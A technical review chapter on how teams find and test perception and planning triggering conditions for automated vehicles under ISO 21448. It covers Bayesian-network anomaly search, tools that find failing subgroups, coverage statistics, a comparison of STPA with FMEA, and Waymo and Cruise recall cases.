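In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), Adee, Gansch and colleagues describe a procedure of this kind, which they first presented in 2021. They wanted to know why a neural network missed cars in LiDAR data.

Experts first draw a Bayesian network. This is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and a table for each effect that gives its probability under every combination of its direct causes. Here the effect was a missed car, and the experts drew arrows to it from occlusion (another object hides the car), truncation (part of the car lies outside the sensor's field of view) and reflections from the road. Weather acts indirectly, by changing the light and the road surface, which affect the reflections.

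The probabilities then come from recorded data, which a test vehicle with four LiDARs on its roof collected mostly on European motorways. For example, if the training part of the data contained 1,000 labelled cars in plain view, without reflections, and the network missed 20 of them, the table would give a 2% probability of missing such a car.

A program then looks for surprises in the remaining 20% of the data. For each car, it looks up the probability of what happened and calculates a p-value, the share of training cars whose outcome was at least as improbable. Missing a car in plain view might have a p-value of 1%, whereas missing a largely hidden one is common and gets a high p-value. The program flags a scene if more than 5% of its cars have p-values below 5%.

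This rule flags a scene with ten cars even if only one is surprising, so it will flag some scenes by chance. An unexpected success also counts as a surprise. If the network nearly always misses largely hidden cars, the program may flag a scene in which the network detects several of them.

Finally, experts look at each flagged scene and either name a cause that the diagram lacks or put the scene down to chance. The team ran the test separately for missed cars, for occlusion and for reflections. Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, gives the full counts:

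| Effect tested | Scenes with a new cause | Scenes with none that experts could name |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | 33 | 29 |
| Occlusion | 65 | 56 |
| Reflection | 13 | 10 |

These counts come from the random divisions of the data that produced the most flagged scenes. On average, the program flagged fewer than 4% of the test scenes, so experts can review all the flagged scenes by hand. The experts found no new cause in nearly half of these scenes, but Adee and colleagues point out that one may still be present.

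For missed detections, the experts named ten kinds of cause a total of 90 times, so they often named several for one scene:

| Proposed cause | Times named |
|---|---|
| Traffic density | 20 |
| Vehicle dimensions | 20 |
| How the data divide the road into lanes | 13 |
| Vehicle activity (parked, stopped or moving) | 11 |
| Error in the reference labels | 8 |
| Driving context (motorway or urban) | 7 |
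| Cars on a trailer | 5 |
| Another lane at a different height | 3 |
| Construction | 2 |
| Road divider | 1 |

### Testing the proposed causes

To check a proposed cause, the team adds it to the diagram, recalculates the tables and counts the flagged scenes again. A drop in the count suggests that the diagram now explains more of the data.

| Change to the diagram | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
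|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects missed detections | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflections | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Driving context affects missed detections | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle activity affects missed detections | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Truncation no longer affects missed detections | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

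The increase for vehicle activity is useful evidence about the test itself, because it shows that adding a variable doesn't automatically lower the count.

The case for traffic density is the strongest, but density doesn't explain why the network misses a car. Adee and colleagues concede that a third factor, absent from the diagram, could be responsible. Engineers should still account for density when they read the figures for occlusion. Cars in dense traffic are both more often hidden and more often missed, so a simple comparison of hidden and visible cars mixes the two effects. When the thesis corrects for this, the probability of missing a largely hidden car in one area around the vehicle rises from 79% to 95%. That would change the decision of a team with a limit of 80%.

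The result for driving context was inconclusive because the data contained only 863 urban points, about 0.4% of the 199,645 from motorways. The study therefore gives developers no grounds for confidence in a vehicle that will drive in a city. The point counts also don't match the paper's statement that the dataset has around 20,000 instances.

The team could not test several other causes, including cars on a trailer, labelling errors, construction and lanes at a different height, because the data had no labels for them. They also didn't test vehicle dimensions, which the experts named as often as traffic density. Even traffic density remains only a potential triggering condition, since the study does not examine how a vehicle would respond after a missed detection.

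### Wrong labels and cars on trailers

Two of the untested causes are the most interesting for specification gaps. The labels serve as the definition of what the network should detect, and both causes raise doubts about that definition.

A labelling error is not a triggering condition in ISO's sense, because it isn't part of the driving scenario. If an annotator marks a car where there is none, a network that detects no car there is correct. But eight mentions of labelling errors in 33 scenes give an engineer a reason to check the annotation process. Correcting the labels is enough if the annotators made careless mistakes, but if they had to guess because the rules didn't tell them what to do, there is a labelling gap, and the training data probably contain the same inconsistency.

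Cars on a trailer can be counted as one object or several. If annotators mark every car but the network reports one long vehicle, the comparison counts each car as missed, and the team may discover that no requirement covers the case.

Adee and colleagues show one scene for which the experts named three causes together: cars on a trailer, labelling errors and vehicle activity. The combination is plausible because "parked", "stopped" and "moving" all awkwardly describe a car standing still on a moving trailer.

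This is better evidence that a method can expose labelling problems in practice than the guideword and STPA studies offer. However, the method works only if the labels are inconsistent. As in simulation, it misses any omission that the labels and the network share.

### Programs that search for failing subgroups

Other researchers have automated the experts' part of the work. Their programs look for sets of images, often called slices, that share a describable property and on which a network does much worse than usual.

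*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to convert images and phrases into lists of numbers. An image and a phrase that describes it get similar lists. Domino groups images that have similar lists and similar errors, then picks the phrase whose list is closest to each group.

To measure how often this works, they built 1,235 test cases with known weaknesses, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The weak subgroup was rare in the training data, had an unusual number of wrong labels, or broke a pattern on which the network had come to rely. The first two resemble a training-data gap and a labelling gap. Domino found 36% of the subgroups, while earlier methods found no more than 23%. For photographs, it also had to name the subgroup:

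| Type of weakness | Right name ranked first | Right name in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rare in the training data | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Misleading pattern | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Wrong labels | 39.0% | 48.7% |

Even when a weakness is known to exist, the program misses it more than half the time. The rare subgroups also made up 1% to 10% of their class, while towed cars probably make up a far smaller share of all cars.

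In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) generate rare images because few are available. They list properties such as viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, describe combinations of them in text, and use an image generator to produce images from the descriptions. A test on minivans had 18,720 possible combinations. They tried 1,230, chosen so that every combination of values for any three properties appeared at least once.

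When shown artificial pictures of a small orange minivan from behind, in front of a snowy forest, one network classified 25% of them as snowploughs and another only 1%. In a third network, changing a single property had no effect, but making all the changes together caused the error in 300 of 1,000 pictures. A checklist that tests one factor at a time would have missed this error. The networks also classified between six and eight of 16 similar real photographs as snowploughs. Metzen and colleagues give no overall success rate on real networks. When they planted errors in a simple classifier, their method usually ranked the right subgroup at or near the top of 100 if it had a suitable image generator and enough pictures.

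More recent programs use language models to suggest which properties of an image might matter. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) has a model propose properties and tag every image with them, then checks which combinations of tags go with poor performance. It found about 500 subgroups on which CLIP performs poorly. To save time, it ignores combinations with fewer than ten images. If a validation set had eleven images of towed cars, the program could examine them as one group, but dividing them into day and night would leave at least one group too small to examine.

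*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses statements such as "a bicycle partly hidden by a person" instead of tags. A language model writes the statements, and a vision-language model scores how well each detected or missed object fits them. The program keeps a statement if errors become more frequent as the score rises. It rejected "very distant cars", for example, because the errors followed no consistent trend.

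They tested it on about 12,000 images, including road scenes from KITTI. Three researchers had defined 21 subgroups of these images on which object detectors perform poorly. The program reported 102 subgroups, of which 74% matched one on the researchers' list, and together they covered 90% of that list. HiBug2 reported 3,666 subgroups, of which 36% matched, and together they covered 71% of the list. Focusing retraining on partly hidden bicycles raised a detector's average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 for ordinary retraining.

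The 90% hit rate isn't comparable with Domino's 36%. A language model judged whether subgroups matched, and the same model had helped to write the statements. More importantly, Zhang and colleagues removed all errors outside the researchers' subgroups from the test. The result therefore shows how well the program recovers weaknesses that people had already recognised, but not whether it can find unknown ones.

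They also compared the sources of the statements. For each known subgroup, they checked what share of the program's ten best-matching images belonged to it. The share was 62% with statements from the language model's general knowledge alone, 21% with statements derived from the images alone, and 73% with both. Much of the program's success thus comes from the model's general knowledge, which works much like an automated checklist.

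*VISLIX* (2025) relies more on human judgement. Experts used this interactive tool to examine a car detector for a validation report, and it produced 13 subgroups. They noticed that the errors in one group occurred mainly at an airport. One expert then searched for cars in snow and assembled a group with five false detections and eight missed cars. The reported precision of 0.38 implies that the group contained only about three correct detections. This justifies a closer look at snow, but the group is too small to show that snow caused the errors.

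All five are general tools for checking vision models and were not built around ISO 21448. A team using one for SOTIF would still have to find out whether a subgroup's errors come from a missing requirement, inconsistent labels or too few examples, and whether those errors make the vehicle behave dangerously.

### Estimating what nobody has found

A team that has named ten causes can use an estimator devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good to get a partial idea of how much it has missed. The probability that the next observation has a cause not seen before is roughly the share of observations so far whose cause has appeared exactly once.

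To see why, we can remove one observation at random from the collection. If it was the only one of its kind, it would have been new to someone who had seen only the others. The share of such observations therefore indicates how often the next one will be new.

There are good reasons to doubt that the experts had found nearly all the causes of missed detections in this kind of data, although the list of causes suggests it. The road divider is the only cause that appears just once, and one in 90 is about 1%.

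The 90 mentions are not independent, because experts often named several causes for one scene. Counting scenes instead gives an estimate of one in 33, or about 3%. The categories are also somewhat arbitrary. If the experts had divided "vehicle dimensions" by type of vehicle, and three types had appeared once each, the estimate from mentions would have risen to 4 in 90.

The 29 unexplained scenes matter much more. If they were all flukes, the chance that the next flagged scene reveals a new cause would be about 1 in 62, or 2%. If each had its own unrecognised cause, the chance would be 30 in 62, or 48%. We can't tell from the counts alone which is closer to the truth. The calculation estimates how often experts will name a new cause, which is a poor measure of completeness when they can't explain nearly half of the scenes.

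Even a reliable estimate would apply only to more driving of the same kind, in this case on European motorways. It also wouldn't show how many causes remain, because a 1% chance of something new could come from a single moderately rare cause or from thousands of extremely rare ones.

A team should fix the amount of data before estimating the chance of a new cause. If it instead recalculates after every drive and stops the first time the estimate falls below a threshold such as 1%, it will tend to stop when the estimate is low by chance. To set the amount in advance, the team needs to know what counts as one independent observation.

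### Whether a target met in one condition holds in another

Once a team has named a condition, it can measure how well the detector works under it. ISO 21448's example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (October 2026) tested whether results carry over from one condition to another.

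Patel and Jung's LiDAR detector combines four separately trained networks. A detection is uncertain if the networks' estimates of a car's position and size differ, or if their confidence scores for the car's existence are low. The system rejects detections whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The performance target is a limit on the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones, averaged over frames. Patel and Jung chose a threshold that met the limit in one condition, such as clear weather, and used it unchanged in another, such as rain. A statistical test then showed that the limit was met, showed that it was exceeded, or was inconclusive.

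They compared near with far cars, clear weather with rain, and the KITTI dataset with nuScenes, another public collection of road recordings. Each dataset had its own detector. They first treated every frame as an independent observation:

- With a limit of 1%, one threshold chosen on nuScenes failed on KITTI in all five random divisions of the data. Some changes of distance also led to failures, but no change of weather did.
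- With a limit of 10%, thresholds chosen for near cars or clear weather failed for far cars or rain in at least four of the five divisions, for at least one of the two measures of uncertainty.

Thresholds that still met the 1% limit in the new condition accepted at most 29% of the correct detections, so the planner would have lost more than 70% of the cars that the detector had correctly found. Patel and Jung therefore recommend also setting a target for missed objects.

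In the rainy recordings, the average share of wrong detections among those accepted rose from 9% to 17%, because there were more wrong detections and they were spread differently over the frames. AUROC, a common measure of how well the uncertainty separates correct from wrong detections, would not have revealed this problem, since it improved slightly from 0.844 to 0.856. Rain itself may not be the cause, because the rainy recordings came from different places with different traffic.

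### Counting recordings instead of frames

Frames from one recording are not independent. The annotated nuScenes frames are half a second apart, in scenes of about 20 seconds, so successive frames show mostly the same cars from nearly the same position. If a wet road sign causes a false car detection, the error may recur in 40 consecutive frames, but the developer has learned about only one sign. Likewise, detecting the same parked car correctly in 40 frames is weak evidence that the system will handle the next parked car correctly.

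When Patel and Jung counted each recording as one observation, only five of their 240 comparisons were conclusive, and all five were passes at the 10% limit. No comparison showed whether a threshold met the 1% limit in a new condition.

The shortage follows from a simple bound. Suppose the true error rate is just above the limit *α*, and each recording either contains an error or doesn't. The probability that *n* independent recordings all happen to be free of errors is then about (1 − *α*)^*n*. To keep the risk of being misled in this way to *δ*, a team needs at least

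*n* ≥ ln *δ* / ln(1 − *α*)

Patel and Jung allow a 5% risk when selecting the threshold and 2.5% when testing it on separate data. The bound then gives these minimum numbers for each condition:

| Limit on wrong detections | Recordings to select a threshold | Recordings to test it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |

A single error in any recording raises the number of recordings required. The nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes, but each part of the data has only 9 to 12 rainy ones, too few to demonstrate even the 10% limit in rain.

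At the 1% limit, a team needs 667 recordings in all. At 20 seconds each, these total less than four hours of driving. The difficulty is recording them on 667 separate occasions, since even different nuScenes scenes can come from one continuous drive and share its weather. The detection rates in this study are specific to a detector that found fewer than half of the annotated cars in nuScenes, but the bound applies to any detector.

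The same arithmetic gives a sounder rule for when to stop searching. If reviewers decide beforehand to examine 299 independent drives and find no new condition, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such drives contain a new condition they would recognise.

Dependence between frames can also hide new causes. Adee acknowledges that training and test data from the same places and times are highly correlated. If an unusual road surface lasted for a whole drive, and frames from that drive were in both sets, its effect would already be in the probability tables and might never look surprising.

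### Hand-written rules and towed cars in the recordings

Recordings suit perception better than planning because detecting an object doesn't itself move the vehicle, whereas a planner's commands change what the sensors would record next. If a planner would have braked where the recorded vehicle drove on, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. A team can still run the planner on recorded scenes and flag moments when its command differs sharply from what the human driver did. If the planner's logic is hand-written, the team can then read the rule responsible and work out which other cases the rule gets wrong. None of the studies in this section tried this.

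Engineers can also use recordings to find a wrong formula. For the car on the flat trailer, they can compare the distance calculated from the camera image with the LiDAR measurement across all recordings. The calculated distance will be too long for this car and for anything else raised above the road. Once these cases are listed together, the faulty assumption is easy to find in the code.

Adee and colleagues' procedure has an advantage over simulation for the car towed backwards, because nobody has to think of the tow truck first. The team would make "reversed heading" the effect in the diagram. A reversed heading would be very improbable for a car in plain view, so the program would flag the scene, and an expert reviewing it would see the truck at once. This works only if the labels give the car's direction of travel rather than the direction its bonnet points.

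A simple query avoids that difficulty by calculating each vehicle's direction of travel from its successive positions and listing vehicles that move at more than 50 km/h against their labelled heading. Few vehicles other than towed ones will do so. If reviewers know of towed cars in the recordings that are missing from the list, the labelling instructions probably have a gap that led some annotators to label the direction of travel and others the direction the bonnet faced. A handful of towed cars is enough to reveal the problem. To show afterwards that a retrained detector meets a 1% limit for towed cars, the team would need at least 667 independent recordings of them, most of which it would probably have to stage.

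## Comparisons of the methods and conditions found after release

The case studies described above tested one method at a time, usually on a system that the method's developers had chosen, so their counts of triggering conditions are not comparable. For example, the 87 conditions for the Tongji road sweeper and the 81 for the highway chauffeur cover different vehicles at very different levels of detail. Researchers can compare methods more fairly by applying several to one system. They can also start with conditions that emerged on public roads and check which methods could have identified them before release.

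### STPA and FMEA on one braking system

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each component could fail and traces the effects up to the whole system. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, compared it with STPA on a forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of a likely crash and brakes if the driver does not respond. Sulaman (2014), in *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, had already analysed the same system and judged the effort moderate. Beer, who had long experience with FMEA in industry, then carried out the FMEA from the same documents without looking at the STPA results. The researchers estimated afterwards, without having measured it, that the two analyses took about the same time.

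Sulaman matched the two lists, Beer reviewed the matches, and the team sorted the hazards by type. The published percentages correspond to these counts, in which one hazard can belong to several types:

| Found by | Hazards | Software | Component failure | Component interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 11 | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| STPA only | 11 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| FMEA only | 8 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

A diagram in the paper shows 13 shared hazards and only nine unique to STPA, which seems to be a counting error. Thirteen FMEA entries have a match among the 22 STPA hazards, but in two cases a pair of entries matches the same hazard. The entries therefore match 11 STPA hazards, and the other 11 are unique to STPA.

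Sulaman and colleagues conclude that FMEA and STPA deliver similar results. The two methods found similar types of hazard, but only 11 of the 30 hazards appear on both lists. STPA missed, for example, a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which had the highest risk score in the FMEA, 80 out of a possible 125.

The overlap also allows a rough estimate of what both analysts missed, using capture-recapture, the calculation biologists use to estimate an animal population from two catches. STPA found 11 of the 19 distinct hazards on the FMEA list, or 58%. If the 22 hazards STPA found were the same share of all hazards, the total would be 22 × 19 / 11 = 38, and eight would be on neither list.

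The estimate of eight missed hazards is fragile, because the same formula gives about 11 without the one match that Beer's review added to Sulaman's original list. Both figures are probably too low, because some hazards are easy to find with any method, which inflates the overlap. The analysts also worked from the same description, taken from patents and published papers, so both would tend to miss any hazard not suggested by it.

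Because each method had only one analyst, the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. Two people using STPA independently might also have produced lists that share only a third of their hazards. A second analysis is likely to find hazards the first missed, but it isn't clear that it has to use a different method.

The study gives some support to the view that STPA is good at finding problems between components. STPA found all five interaction hazards, while FMEA found three. STPA also produced more detailed causes, including delayed and missing signals. In FMEA, analysts normally consider one cause at a time, which is a serious limitation for SOTIF because some conditions are dangerous only in combination, such as fog and dark paint for a LiDAR.

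The comparison is less informative about triggering conditions. Typical hazards on the lists are a missing brake signal and unnecessary braking caused by a false one, and a tester can't build a road scene from either. The team also deliberately assumed a simple version of object detection and treated the radar, camera and other sensors as one unit, so the study provides no evidence about learned perception.

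### Other comparisons

*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2021) compares four methods for automatic emergency braking. FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, models how normal variations in several activities can combine to produce an unexpected result. The paper evaluates the four methods using a theory of how people come to accept and use technology, and discusses combining them.

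Acceptance matters because engineers who abandon a method halfway find few triggering conditions. But it is a poor substitute for counting confirmed conditions, since an analyst can be comfortable with a method and still miss many of them. Sulaman and Beer used a similar theory, and each rated their own method. Sulaman found it hard to identify causes with STPA, partly because there were so many, whereas Beer rated the corresponding step of FMEA as moderately difficult. A method can therefore score lower on acceptance because it is more thorough.

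Some comparisons favour STPA more clearly. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* concludes that STPA is a better choice than functional hazard analysis, in which analysts consider what happens if each function is lost or goes wrong. The paper's criteria include effects that arise between systems, which STPA was designed to find.

Sulaman and colleagues point out that STPA's developers took part in earlier comparisons that favoured it. In one, an STPA of an air traffic procedure produced 19 safety requirements that the official analyses lacked. Those requirements are useful for air traffic, but a later analysis has an advantage over an earlier one whatever its method. Before STPA could be credited with the difference, a fresh team would also have to repeat the official method to see how many requirements that added.

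None of these studies was designed to isolate learned perception, and they all compare one form of desk analysis with another. A comparison of experts with automated search or data analysis on the same vehicle would be more useful to a SOTIF team, but the tests of fuzzers and subgroup finders covered earlier mostly compared programs with other programs.

A fair comparison of the methods would assign several teams to each one, give every team the same number of working hours, and use one vehicle whose software stays fixed. Testers would run every condition the teams proposed and credit each method only with those that made the vehicle behave dangerously. The researchers could then see whether results differed more between methods than between teams using the same method.

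### A towed pickup and a bus with a hidden front

Without such trials, failures on the road are the next best test. Manufacturers in the United States must report safety defects to NHTSA, and their reports sometimes describe a triggering condition in detail.

One of them concerns a real case of the car towed backwards. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a truck in Phoenix was towing a pickup backwards on 11 December 2023. The truck was driving straight ahead in a turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo car approached from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. The relative speeds were low and nobody was hurt.

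Waymo traced the collisions to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion. A vehicle towed backwards rolls on its front wheels, which steer. If they are turned, the vehicle moves out to one side and stays at an angle to the tow truck. According to the report, the defect is limited to this arrangement.

In the hypothetical case used throughout these sections, the recovery truck pulls the car straight behind it. If a team had listed "vehicle towed backwards" in its catalogue and tested only a straight tow, the software that failed in Phoenix could have passed the test and been released. To find the failure, the team would also have needed to vary the towing angle and the sideways offset.

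The report doesn't say whether hand-written rules or a network made the prediction. If the prediction came from a rule that towed vehicles follow the vehicle in front, the defect was an omitted requirement. If a network learned to predict motion from recorded traffic, the defect was more likely a gap in the training data, because few recordings would contain a pickup at this angle.

Waymo called the configuration "exceptionally rare" and updated all 444 affected vehicles. However, large fleets do encounter rare conditions. A condition that arises once in 5 million km has about a 10% chance of appearing in a 500,000 km test programme, but a fleet that covers a million km a week will encounter it every five weeks on average. As the second collision shows, one unusual vehicle can also encounter several cars from the same fleet, all with the same weakness.

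The robotaxi company Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a collision between one of its cars and an articulated bus in San Francisco on 23 March 2023. The bus pulled out of a stop in front of the car, which detected both the front and rear sections of the bus. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed down, but the software predicted its motion as if the hidden front section were still moving forward and would pull the rear section along. The car therefore braked too late and ran into the back of the bus.

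This is a gap in the prediction logic, whether people wrote that logic or a network learned it. The logic lacks a requirement that measurements of the part of a vehicle the sensors can see should override assumptions about a part they can't. The constraint that STPA suggests for the towed car also puts measurements above assumptions. An analyst could write the prediction requirement without thinking of a bus.

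A search with perfect object lists would probably have missed the problem. The simulator would have reported the position and speed of the front section throughout, so the software would never have had to estimate them. The test needs an object list that omits objects while they are hidden, even if the rest of perception is perfect.

Cruise introduced the faulty behaviour in a software release on 12 January, so even a careful analysis of the previous release could not have found it. Cruise replaced that release on 25 March, two days after the collision.

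### School buses and police signals

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that shows flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. Every American driver learns this rule, so the scenario was already known when Waymo's cars began to pass stopped school buses in September 2025.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to a conflict between the requirement to stay stopped for a school bus and features for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. After a car had stopped, its software could classify it as blocking the bus and make it drive on to clear the way.

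These features had existed for some time without causing the problem, which appeared only with the release of 20 August 2025. That release changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users, and as a result the software more often determined that the vehicle was in their way. The existing features and the new predictions could each have looked acceptable when reviewed separately, much as the stop-sign rules and lane-following rules did in Apollo.

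No requirement ensured that staying stopped for a school bus took precedence. STPA directly prompts analysts to check for this, because a stop that ends too soon falls under one of its standard types of unsafe action. The guideword "conflicting" might also have exposed the omission. But the change that triggered the problem was in prediction, so a team that had analysed only the planner would have had no obvious reason to repeat the analysis.

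Waymo found the behaviour by analysing its own driving data, but only after the release had exposed the public to it. Field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the wide rollout. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and identified the cause, and a fix reached all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour but no collisions.

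The fix may have been incomplete. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix was adequate, and that NHTSA said most of the incidents happened after the update. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, and that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026.

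The fix failed if the later incidents had the same cause as the earlier ones, but it may have worked as intended if they had a different cause. A team that tested only whether the car still drove on to clear the way for a bus could not tell which had happened, so the tests after a fix should cover the full requirement to stay stopped.

In November 2026, Waymo recalled its fleet for a second, similar defect, in which cars failed to stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo had already corrected the defect when it filed the recall. The reports don't establish a common cause, but an analyst who had listed every reason for a car to stay stopped, and asked what might end each stop early, would have identified both defects.

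### Flooded and closed lanes

A system can detect a danger and still fail because its planner responds too weakly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane, possibly too deep to cross, on a faster road. Perception worked at least in part, so the most obvious gap is in the planner's rules for responding. A checklist of road conditions would naturally include standing water, and an engineer could find the problem by checking what speed the planner chooses when there is water on the road.

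Motorway lane closures are harder to interpret. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars failed to recognise signs for a closed ramp and drove into a planned construction zone. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says that in the May events the system wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards on the motorway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone.

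The "and/or", which Waymo kept when it amended the report on 2 July, covers two different defects. If the car recognised the closure and entered it to avoid something else, the rules set the wrong priority. If the car did not recognise the closure, the defect is in perception, and may be a missing definition of a closed lane, inconsistent labels or too few examples. An engineer with the logs could replay the events with a correct description of the closure. If the car still drove between the cones, there would be a fault in planning.

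According to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of NHTSA's entry for the recall, Waymo began installing a fix on 16 June and resumed motorway driving on 25 June. The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing all lanes of traffic, and briefly drove onto the hard shoulder.

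California then barred the cars from its motorways, and Waymo stopped motorway trips nationwide. Waymo issued two new recalls within days of the ban (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The recall for closed lanes covers 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of November its only remedy was still to keep the cars off motorways.

The 11 autumn incidents do not show whether the summer fix made a difference, because the fleet had grown and these reports do not give the distances driven on motorways. They do show the importance of describing conditions precisely. A sign at a closed ramp, a gap between cones and a row of police cars all mean that a lane is closed, but they may have almost no visual features in common for a learned detector, so a system can handle one and fail on the others. A catalogue with a single entry for "lane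 closure" would have been correct but too general to test.

The incidents also clustered, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. Cars that meet the same closure on the same day provide little independent evidence, so the 13 spring events for which Waymo gives dates amount to perhaps three observations.

### Two older crashes

The fatal Tesla crash of 2016, in which the camera system missed a white trailer against a bright sky, is the clearest perception failure among the cases. An analysis of contrast would have identified this condition directly. However, people outside the company cannot easily tell whether the cause was a limit of the camera or a shortage of similar trailers in the training data.

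In the 2018 Uber crash, the gap in hand-written logic was the rule that erased the pedestrian's movement history whenever the perception system changed her class. She was pushing a bicycle, and unclear instructions for labelling people who do so could have contributed to the changing classifications, though this is a guess.

### Naming a condition and showing that the system fails

In each case, at least one method could have led an analyst to the condition. The tests in the last column serve a different purpose, because they would have to run the actual software.

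| Case | How an analyst could have named the condition | Test that could have shown the failure |
|---|---|---|
| White trailer (Tesla) | Sensor analysis of an object as bright as its background | Run the detector on pale vehicles against bright skies |
| Pedestrian with bicycle (Uber) | "Intermittent" applied to an object's class | Change the class repeatedly in the planner's object list |
| Articulated bus (Cruise) | "Part of" applied to a vehicle's visibility | Remove the front section from the list, then brake the bus |
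| Towed pickup (Waymo) | "Other than" applied to a vehicle's orientation | Vary the towing angle and offset in simulation |
| School bus (Waymo) | STPA's prompt for an action that ends too soon | Repeat old school-bus tests on the August release, with long stops |
| Flooded lane (Waymo) | Checklist of road conditions | Simulate flooded lanes at several speeds |
| Closed lanes (Waymo) | Checklist of roadworks, with guidewords applied to signs and cones | Drive through varied closures with perception running |

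The middle column overstates the value of desk analysis. An analyst who names an articulated bus with a hidden front has identified one potential triggering condition among hundreds, but has not shown that this car will fail. The Cruise software failure required the bus to disappear partly from view and then brake within a few seconds. The software might have passed a test in which the bus drove on or braked much later.

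In the school-bus and construction cases, the broad condition was easy to name. Waymo's engineers knew of school buses, and the software had features for them, but the engineers lacked a test that showed how a vehicle running the August release behaved after it had stopped. Rerunning a large set of old scenarios, with variations, after every change would have helped more than a better guideword list.

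Search also has an advantage that the table does not fully show. A program that varies towing angles at random can find the dangerous range even if the engineer expects the straight tow to be the hardest case. But somebody still has to put a towed vehicle in the simulator, so neither the search nor the analyst's list, which identifies what to include, would have been enough alone here.

The seven cases are weak evidence of how often failures come from perception rather than logic. In the five recall cases described in detail, the companies point to prediction twice and to the choice of action twice. For the closed lanes, they leave open whether the problem was in perception or priorities. Perception may still fail often, because a detector can miss a car for half a second thousands of times without affecting the vehicle, and such errors don't lead to recalls.

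### Hindsight and missing records

It is easy to connect the guideword "other than" to a pickup sticking out at an angle behind a truck once that condition is known. The same guideword also leads to hundreds of other arrangements that never caused a crash. A fair test would give analysts a description of the system from before the event, without telling them the outcome, and measure how often they name the condition and how many other conditions they name with it.

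Lists published before the event offer a partial test of this kind. CV-HAZOP came out in 2015, a year before the Tesla crash, and covered overexposure and missing texture, both of which fit a plain white trailer against a bright sky. The highway chauffeur study of 2020 included towed vehicles three years before the Phoenix collisions, although it linked them to incomplete detection rather than incorrect motion prediction. These are successes, but CV-HAZOP had 947 entries, and a developer in 2015 could not have known that the combination of overexposure and missing texture was more urgent than reflections inside the lens.

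Recalls are also a biased sample because they exclude conditions that a team found and fixed before release. Suppose STPA finds 95 of the 100 gaps in a company's planner, and an informal review finds five of the ten gaps in its maps. Five gaps of each kind remain at release. If each leads to a recall, the two methods will look equally good by recall count, even though STPA found 95% of the gaps and the review found 50%.

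What becomes public also depends on the type of vehicle. Waymo and Cruise own their fleets, record what the cars do and can trace an odd manoeuvre to a software release. In a car that needs supervision, the driver may brake in time and forget about it. A near miss with a towed vehicle would then be recorded only in the manufacturer's data, if at all.

Even a detailed recall report can omit how the company searched for triggering conditions before release, which is the information that matters most for comparing methods. Waymo's school-bus, construction and towed-pickup reports do not describe this search, and companies rarely publish such analyses. Waymo also left the field for the cause of the defect on NHTSA's form empty in the school-bus and construction reports, and marked it as not reported for the towed pickup. The defect descriptions partly make up for the missing causes, especially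 for the school buses.

A defect on the road therefore doesn't prove that the search failed, because engineers may have known about the condition and accepted it as rare or mild. ISO 21448 requires the team to judge whether the response to each condition is acceptable. After the collisions with the towed pickup, Waymo based its assessment on low likelihood and low severity. Before deciding on the school bus recall, its safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses. If a team had accepted a condition before release for similar reasons, the later recall would be evidence about its estimate of the risk, not its method of discovery.

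A company can settle the question for its own cases by going back to its files:

| What the files show | What needs attention |
|---|---|
| The team never listed the condition | The methods for finding conditions |
| The team listed it only in broad terms | The level of detail, such as towing angle |
| The team listed it in detail but did not test it | The choice of tests |
| The team tested it on an earlier release | Retesting after changes |
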